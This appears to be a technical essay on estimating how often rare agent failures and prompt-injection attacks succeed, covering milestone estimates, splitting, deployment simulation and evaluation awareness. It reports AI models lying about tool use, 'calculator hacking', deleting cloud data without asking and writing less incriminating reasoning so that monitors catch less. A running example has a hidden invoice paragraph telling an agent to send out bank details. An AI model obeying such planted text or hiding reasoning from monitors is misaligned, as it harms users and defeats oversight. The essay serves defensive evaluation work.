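An attack that depends on several steps in a row may succeed so rarely that a tester never sees it succeed. The hidden paragraph in the invoice task works only if the agent opens the supplier's document, treats the paragraph as an instruction, looks up the bank details and sends them out. If the agent took each step one time in ten, the attack would succeed once in 10,000 runs, and a tester with forty runs would almost certainly report a success rate of zero.

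The milestone method estimates an agent's success rate on a long task without requiring a full success. The tester divides the task into stages, starts the agent several times at the beginning of each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the stages' success rates. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They wanted to know whether an agent could complete dangerous tasks on its own, but the arithmetic is the same when an outsider is steering the agent.

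### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

For tasks in which an agent tries to spread or sustain itself, Phuong and colleagues (2024) used a human-written solution to prepare a starting state for each milestone, then ran the agent ten times from each. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), Phuong and colleagues concluded from this that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. That figure is the upper end of a 97.5% credible interval, which assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test.

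With the same starting assumption, forty failed runs of the whole task would give an upper end of about 8.6%, or 1 in 12. Multiplying the stages gives an upper end more than 200 times smaller, but its reliability depends on how well the multiplication can be justified.

### Ten tasks to check the estimates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on tasks easy enough that they could measure the agent's success rate directly. They built ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as following a chain of puzzles through a set of folders or working out who failed to give a present in a gift exchange. GPT-4o did six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. They ran each task 100 times in full and each milestone 100 times. They started each later milestone from a randomly chosen successful run of the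 previous one by the same agent, with the number of messages that run had left.

They graded the full runs in two ways. The strict rule required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, while the other required only a correct final answer. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict rule | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
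| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, the measured rate fell inside the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low for all ten. Two of those seven misses were smaller than two percentage points, too small a difference for 100 runs to detect, but the scavenger hunt's true rate was about twice the estimate.

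The direction of the error was predictable, because any run that passes the strict rule also passes the looser one. The experiment measured the size of the error. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, but the agents still found many routes to the answer that skipped or reordered a milestone, and more capable agents may well find more.

In an attack test, underestimating the chance of success is more dangerous than overestimating it. The invoice agent, for example, may not need to look up the bank details because they are already in its spreadsheet. A tester who requires a lookup as the third milestone would leave out every attack that succeeds without one.

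Phuong and colleagues had a second method for tasks that an agent couldn't complete even in stages. At each step, the model proposes several actions, which the tester sorts from most to least probable. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the *i*-th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). This factor is at most one half, even at a step where every proposed action would work. On "double then double", where GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, this method gave an estimate of 0.4%, or about one half to the eighth power. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates bore little relation to the measured rates.

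### When the product is right

Multiplying stages doesn't require them to be independent. For any two events, the probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

The difficulty is in measuring the second factor. Let *d*₂(*s*) be the share of runs that arrive in state *s*, among those that complete stage one, and let *q*₂(*s*) be the chance of completing stage two from there. Then

P(stage two given stage one) = Σₛ *d*₂(*s*) · *q*₂(*s*)

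A tester who starts every run from one supplied state *s*\* measures *q*₂(*s*\*) instead. The product is therefore right if every successful run passes the milestones in the given order and the supplied states give the same average success rate as the states the agent reaches by itself.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the second condition fails. Half of the agent's own runs reach stage two with a tidy set of files, and 90% of those runs succeed at that stage. The other half arrive with a messy set, and 10% succeed. A person who writes the starting state will probably write a tidy one, so the test would give an estimate of 90% for stage two, when the true rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

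With a third stage, the tester also has to account for which runs complete stage two. If each run stays tidy or messy and the success rates stay the same, 90% of the runs that complete stage two are tidy. The success rate for stage three is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and the rate for completing both stages is 50% × 82% = 41%. A tester who supplied only tidy states would overestimate this rate at 81%. Using the even split for both stages would give 25%, an underestimate.

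Agent script, the task with the lowest estimate in the table, shows how much a real agent can depend on its starting state. GPT-3.5 had to modify a small program, run it and modify it again. Only seven of 100 runs completed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and runs that continued from those solutions almost never completed the second. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. Dividing both figures by the first-stage rate of about 7% suggests that the agent completed the second stage more than half the time from the human-written program and about 1% of the time from its own. It is unclear which estimate was closer to the truth. The strict rate for the whole task, 1%, comes from a single success in 100 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%, a range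 that includes both estimates.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case where a hidden cause decides at the start whether every attempt in a deployment will succeed or fail. If the cause favours the attacker 10% of the time, separate tests of two stages will each show a 10% success rate, and multiplying those rates gives 1% for the pair. The true rate is 10%, because any run that passes the first stage will also pass the second. The researchers use the term "transport assumption" for the belief that prepared states are a safe guide to the agent's own states, and point out that milestone tests don't check it.

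### Attackers who keep their progress

The 2024 bound was for a single trial, but attackers can try repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* finds that the growth in risk over repeated attempts depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, they have to complete all the stages in an unbroken run. If they keep each completed stage, for example because a stolen password stays valid, they lose only the failed attempt.

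If a task has four stages and each try at a stage has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries in total completes the task in about one in 6 million campaigns when any failure erases all progress. An attacker who keeps progress after a failure completes it in about one in 23,000, roughly 250 times as often.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the forty failures on "Implement paper". If a failure erases all progress, they can claim with 97.5% confidence that an agent with up to 169 attempts completes the task at most 1% of the time. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the claim holds only up to ten attempts, so an agent that completes all four stages can fail at most six times along the way. All of these figures depend on the transport assumption and assume that there is no other route to the goal.

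### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, an older method for simulating rare events, restarts runs only from states that the simulated system reached by itself, not from supplied states. The idea goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles passing through matter. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a simple version for computer networks, in which the simulator saves its complete state whenever a run reaches the next level, so later runs can start there.

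With an agent, the tester would run the task 1,000 times from the beginning and save a checkpoint each time the agent completes stage one. If 100 runs do so, the estimated success rate for stage one is 10%. The tester then starts ten new runs from each of the 100 checkpoints, saves a checkpoint from each run that completes stage two, and repeats this for each later stage. The estimate for the whole attack is the product of the observed success rates. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis that recommends keeping the expected number of runs roughly constant from stage to stage. Starting ten runs from each checkpoint does this when one run in ten completes a stage.

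With five stages at 10% each, the whole event has a probability *p* of 1 in 100,000. If a tester simply runs the whole task *N* times, the relative error (the standard error divided by *p*) is

√((1 − *p*) / (*N* · *p*))

To bring this down to 10%, the tester needs about 10 million runs. With splitting and *N* runs per stage, the relative error is approximately

√(Σᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*N* · *p*ᵢ))

where *p*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i*. For 1,000 runs per stage this is √(5 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 21%, from only 5,000 partial runs. A relative error of 10% takes about 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total. These figures assume that the runs within a stage are independent, which they are not if several start from the same checkpoint.

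Small samples remain a problem. With ten runs per stage, as in the 2024 evaluation, at least one of the five stages would show no successes about 88% of the time, which would make the overall estimate zero. Phuong and colleagues therefore reported an upper bound.

Splitting gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over many repetitions of the test, if the tester follows some strict rules:

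- The tester fixes the stages and the number of runs in advance, and every route to the final event has to pass through all the stages.
- Each checkpoint restores everything that affects what happens next, including the outside world, the clock and the number of steps left.
- The tester restarts from all successful runs equally, or picks among them at random. Choosing the neatest one would bring back the tidy-state error.
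- Every continuation uses the same model and scaffold, with fresh randomness. A cache that returned an earlier reply would break this rule.
- If no run completes a stage, the tester records a zero and doesn't keep trying until one does.

Some versions of the method choose the milestones during the test, for example by discarding the runs that have made the least progress. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the resulting estimate can still be unbiased, provided the replacement runs come from exactly the right distribution. A tester who moved a milestone after reading the transcripts would not have this guarantee.

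### Events without obvious stages

Splitting needs a measure of progress, and some failures don't have one. An agent that works normally for 180 steps and then deletes a database goes from no visible progress to complete failure in one action. The ideal measure would be the probability, at each point, that the failure will eventually happen. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that its value at the first step is the probability the tester wants to estimate.

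Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators try weighted ensemble sampling, a relative of splitting that doesn't need fixed stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied it to text generation. The program generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It copies responses in sparse groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the sum of the final weights of the responses that show the rare behaviour. It is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but a poor grouping makes it less precise.

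In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best groupings used the model's internal activity early on and a toxicity score later, and were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping 0.18 times. The twofold gain is far smaller than the gain in the hundreds predicted for splitting with five known stages. Liu and colleagues report that their best estimates come within 1–4% of the reference value, but that value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it has an error of close to 30%.

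Yang and colleagues instead alter the model's weights so that the rare event becomes common, then correct for the change when they calculate the probability. In the settings they could check best, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The method requires access to the weights. They tested it on the text output of two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, so it is uncertain how well it would work for a long task with tools.

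### Forty branches can be worth three runs

Branches from one prefix are not independent trials, because they share everything that happened before the checkpoint. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the outcomes of two such branches. It equals the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prefixes:

*ρ* = Var(*q*(*s*)) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the average success rate and *q*(*s*) is the rate from state *s*. With *k* prefixes and *m* branches from each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

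(*p*(1 − *p*) / *km*) · (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Independent runs would give only the first factor. The *km* branches therefore carry as much information as

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. For 40 branches from one prefix with *ρ* = 0.3, it is 40 / 12.7 ≈ 3.1. However many branches the tester adds, it never exceeds 1/*ρ*, or 3.3. Ten prefixes with four branches each have an effective sample size of 21.

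This makes the shared prefix less useful for estimating the average success rate, even though it cut the step count for forty variants by 73%. That test used 2,150 steps but provides about as much information about the average as three full runs, which take 600 steps.

A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. In the earlier example, where the attack succeeded 80% of the time in a fifth of the agent's states and 5% of the time in the rest, *ρ* is 0.56. In the tidy and messy example it is 0.64.

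The correlation also affects the experiments above. Højmark and colleagues ran the second stage of agent script 100 times, but from only seven successful prefixes. If *ρ* was 0.3 and they used the prefixes about equally, those runs gave about as much information as 20 independent ones, and an interval that treats them as 100 independent runs is too narrow. In the five-stage splitting example, ten restarts from each checkpoint with *ρ* = 0.3 would raise the relative error from 21% to roughly 38%. Plain sampling would still need about 700,000 full runs to match that.

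### How many branches per prefix

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more prefixes and more branches. If a prefix costs *c*₁ and a branch costs *c*₂, a budget *C* pays for *k* = *C* / (*c*₁ + *m* · *c*₂) prefixes. Substituting this into the variance gives

(*p*(1 − *p*) / *C*) · (*c*₁ + *m* · *c*₂) · (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*)

When the brackets are multiplied out, one term grows with *m* (*m* · *c*₂ · *ρ*) and one shrinks (*c*₁(1 − *ρ*)/*m*). The variance is smallest where the two are equal:

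*m* = √((*c*₁/*c*₂) · (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

More branches make sense when prefixes are long compared with branches or when the outcome depends little on the prefix. In the invoice task, a prefix takes 150 steps and a branch takes 50, so *c*₁/*c*₂ is 3. With *ρ* = 0.3, the best number of branches is 2.6. The table shows what 8,000 steps, the length of 40 full runs, can achieve at different correlations.

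| Correlation *ρ* | Good division of 8,000 steps | Worth in independent runs | One prefix, 157 branches: worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 prefixes × 17 branches | 117 | 61 |
| 0.05 | 16 prefixes × 7 branches | 86 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 32 prefixes × 2 branches | 49 | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 32 prefixes × 2 branches | 41 | 1.8 |

At the two higher correlations, branching is hardly better than 40 full runs. It would help more if the attack came later in the task, because each prefix would then take more compute relative to a branch.

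The tester can estimate *ρ* from a pilot test with two branches per prefix. The two outcomes should differ in a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) of the pairs, where *p* is the success rate. With a success rate of 20%, two independent runs would differ 32% of the time, so if only 16% of the pairs differ, *ρ* is about 0.5. A few dozen pairs give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to choose between two branches per prefix and fifteen.

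Sharing prefixes is more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often one succeeds. If a tester tries two wordings from each prefix, a prefix that makes the agent unusually vulnerable raises both success rates, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 and equal success rates, the difference has 30% less variance than it would with separate prefixes. The tester still needs several prefixes, because which wording works better may depend on the starting state.

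## OpenAI's deployment simulation: new models on old conversations

In its deployment simulation, OpenAI takes conversations with a released model, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and estimates from the results how often the new model will misbehave once people use it. Any conversation with a user can serve as the prefix for a new reply, so a company with a product in use already has millions of prefixes. Running the agent to get each one would take a lot of compute.

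The method tests models on ordinary traffic, not attacks. It is still useful to adversarial testers because OpenAI can compare each estimate with what happened after release, which shows how far off a test can be when a model continues a history that a different model wrote.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to and including that message. They replace the old model's reply with one written by the new model. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the new reply for each kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

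Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a company's revenue in each of two years and then for the growth rate. GPT-5.4 is given both questions, along with GPT-5.2's answer to the first, and responds to the second. If it uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the grader records a case of "calculator hacking".

Eleven of the 20 behaviours on the list are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tool results or claiming to have finished work that the model didn't do.

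Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the main results are about chat.

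In the notation used earlier, the simulation replaces *d(s)*, the states that arise when people use the new model, with *μ(s)*, the states that arose when people used the old one. It generates only one continuation per prefix, which makes sense because OpenAI can get new prefixes with almost no effort.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not strictly pre-release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

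### Good at direction, no better than last month's rate

For the three later models, the forecasts and the observed rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that puts the common and rare ones in the right order will correlate well. The published GPT-5.4 figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods.

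The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

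The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better overall than the previous model's rates. The results didn't support it (*p* = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It had the smaller error on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but on only three of the other nine. This difference is partly a result of grouping behaviours by how much they changed, since using the previous model's rates amounts to forecasting no change, which is accurate where little changed and inaccurate where a lot did. Before release, nobody knows which group a behaviour will fall into.

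The other baseline was OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremist content. No model produced any in response to the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the prompts in seven. This is modest evidence in favour of the simulation, because there are so few cases.

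### Environment error and prefix error

When a forecast is wrong, either the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or the old conversations differed from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the true rate then splits into two factors:

forecast / true rate = (rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / true rate)

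All the rates except the true one come from running GPT-5.4 in simulation. The first factor is the prefix error, since only the source of the history changes. The second is the environment error, since the model and the source of the histories stay the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation. Running the same model on its own prefixes serves the same purpose as the placebo continuations in ReplayRCA.

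The two errors can cancel out. If the simulation doubles a rate and the old prefixes halve it, the forecast will be correct despite both errors.

The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Flaws in the environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking, which depends on a tool. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

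OpenAI repeated the check in its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol by running GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes. The median environment error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

OpenAI has now also run two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations from the same deployment and reported the difference between them, which removes any bias that affects both equally. For example, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. An attack tester can compare two versions of an agent the same way, even if the test environment makes both rates too high or too low. The method fails if the bias affects only one version, as it might if only that version tends to misuse a badly simulated tool.

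OpenAI has also found it hard to keep checking its forecasts. It changed the simulation so much after the GPT-5.5 report that it could no longer fairly compare that report's forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates.

### Why borrowed histories may do more harm elsewhere

A prefix error of at most 2.5-fold is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse old transcripts, but it reflects changes in users' messages as well as the effect of another model's replies, because the GPT-5.2 prefixes date from December and January and the GPT-5.4 prefixes from March. Rates also drift while the model stays the same. For the median behaviour, they varied more within a deployment than between successive deployments, although OpenAI's system prompt updates may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that testers should probably use the most recent conversations they have.

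However, many of the prefixes may contain little text written by the old model, and they contain none if the sampled message is the first in its conversation. The invoice agent's prefix, by contrast, consists mostly of 150 actions and their results. A cleaner test would keep the users' messages and replace only the earlier replies, though the users might then seem to answer things that nobody had said.

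GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related models from the same company. If a tester gives a model a history produced by another company's model, the two models may differ more in style, tool use and how carefully they check documents.

The figure is also an average over a very large number of conversations. If GPT-5.2's replies make GPT-5.4 more likely to misbehave in some conversations and less likely in others, most of the effect cancels. The effects don't cancel this way in an attack test with one to ten prefixes. In the earlier invented example, a single detail of the history, the emails with the supplier, made a 16-fold difference.

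Finally, the simulation stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about single bad replies in a chat. In a long attack, errors can multiply. If an unsuitable history multiplies the agent's success rate by 1.5 at each of five stages, the estimate for the whole attack will be 7.6 times the true rate.

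### A tool simulator that reads the recording

Coding agents make the environment problem much harder. A session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and network services. Restoring them all to their state weeks earlier is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 act as a tool simulator and invent the results. They worked from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. The simulator could draw on four sources:

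- The original session. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, and a similar call gets a plausible variation. This also reproduces failures such as a service that was briefly down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files that the user hadn't yet saved to the project's history. The simulator can run commands on this copy and return the real output.
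- A database of past tool calls and results from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look something up without changing it.

To test realism, OpenAI showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared history and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four sources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

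Petri's invented audits mostly scored below 30% on a similar test. The tool simulator had an easier test, though, because its judge saw a real history in both versions and only the last turn differed. The 49.5% also depends on the judge. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol judge its own simulated turns, the model picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

A convincing simulation could still produce more or less misbehaviour than real use. The team checked for this by running GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulated misalignment rates matched those in real use "just about, within error bars".

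A later forecast was also roughly correct. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and monitoring inside OpenAI then found an increase of similar size. For that test, OpenAI took prefixes from both GPT-5.5 and a late test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and had both final models continue each one. Some prefixes therefore came from nearly the same model as the one being tested, which should reduce the prefix error.

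For the invoice agent, a simulator like this could supply what a plain replay lacks, such as a supplier's answer in the supplier's usual style. But the original session helps least when the new run departs from it. A successful attack causes such a departure, so the simulation would be least reliable in the runs that matter most. The simulator is also a language model and may read the hidden paragraph, so the tester would have to make sure that it doesn't follow the instructions in it.

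### Evaluation awareness on real prefixes

Real conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare GPT-5.2 in real use, in simulation and in standard evaluations. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the second, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. For the third, a monitor checked for any reasoning about how the model would be graded or watched, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

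| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming evaluations | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking evaluations | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The judge seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

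All three rates are slightly lower in simulation than in real use. A comment under the paper's forum version, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests that this is because models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen less often in simulation. If so, the lower rates are a sign of a small environment error.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. The results therefore show that the simulation itself gives the model few clues that it is being tested, but they don't show whether a model notices that another model wrote its earlier turns (prefill awareness). An attack test would also add a hidden instruction to the history, and that instruction might look like a test even if everything around it is real.

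Newer models may also behave differently. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra brings up evaluation in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is also less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. This weakens the simulation, because the graders use the reasoning to detect most kinds of deception. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could be because its reasoning contains less evidence for the monitor to find.

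### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to have their chats published. The team had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Using the WildChat results, the team could correctly identify which of two models was better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

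Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found larger errors. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. The simulation did reveal GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right frequency, although the old chats contained none, so replaying old chats can reveal faults that are new in a model.

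For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat has few agentic conversations, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. A tester who wants to attack agents late in a task will find few starting points there. The public Claude Code sessions that Lim and Neo used are closer to what such a tester needs, but nobody has checked whether they give accurate rates.

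Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 Thinking found anything misaligned in a reply. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists of everyday chat, in which some people only say hello. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, may account for much of Petri's overall score. They had to infer some of the model names in the Petri chart from release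 dates, which makes the match a little less certain.

### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, and describes the method as a complement to red-teaming. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the oversampling, much like the rare-event methods that other researchers have tried on text generation.

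Oversampling can't help with an attack that nobody has tried yet, because no old conversation contains it. But a tester can add the attack to the prefixes of old conversations. A company whose agents process invoices could take a thousand real sessions at the point where the agent is about to open an outside document, put the hidden paragraph in that document, and let the new model continue with a tool simulator. Each session would supply a different starting state, and the mix would be close to what the agent meets in real use. The company could then estimate how often the attack works once it is in place, but would need another way to estimate how often anyone will plant it.

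## Planted errors and inherited drift: how a supplied history changes later behaviour

OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. These differed from GPT-5.4's own conversations in both the older model's replies and what users had asked. To isolate the effect of the history, an experimenter can keep the task fixed and change only the content of the earlier turns.

Researchers have tested how a supplied history changes later behaviour by planting arithmetic mistakes in a model's earlier answers, and by letting agents take over from a model that had strayed from its goal. Bad histories mostly made the models do worse, though some models recovered completely. A history can also be better than anything the agent would have produced, and a test that starts from it will miss the agent's weaknesses.

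### A running total with planted mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long task that needed no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. In the main experiment the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

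Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in this test, was nearly perfect in the first turn. A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). Qwen3-32B's chance fell below one half within 15 turns because its accuracy dropped as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its last reported total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop isn't just the result of an early mistake carried through later totals.

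Accuracy could drop because the history gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted mistakes rose, even though the history stayed the same length. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors after seeing its own past errors.

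A tester who scripted a faultless history and started one of these models at turn 100 would therefore find almost nothing wrong. The same model would do worse if it had worked through the first 99 turns itself, because its history would contain some mistakes. The gap would be small for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

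How common this is in realistic tasks is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning looked like the cause in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). But an agent that keeps rephrasing the same search, for example, may be stuck for other reasons.

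### Reasoning helps in some tasks

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was a planted mistake. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers in their new reasoning.

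The model can easily ignore old answers in this task, since all the words are still in the conversation and it can add up their numbers again. An invoice agent that copied a figure wrongly at step 40 has a bigger problem, because the spreadsheet now contains the wrong figure and later totals depend on it.

Reasoning didn't protect every model from the errors it was given. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still did worse after planted mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and looked only at the cases where the model correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those cases, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft, while Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better.

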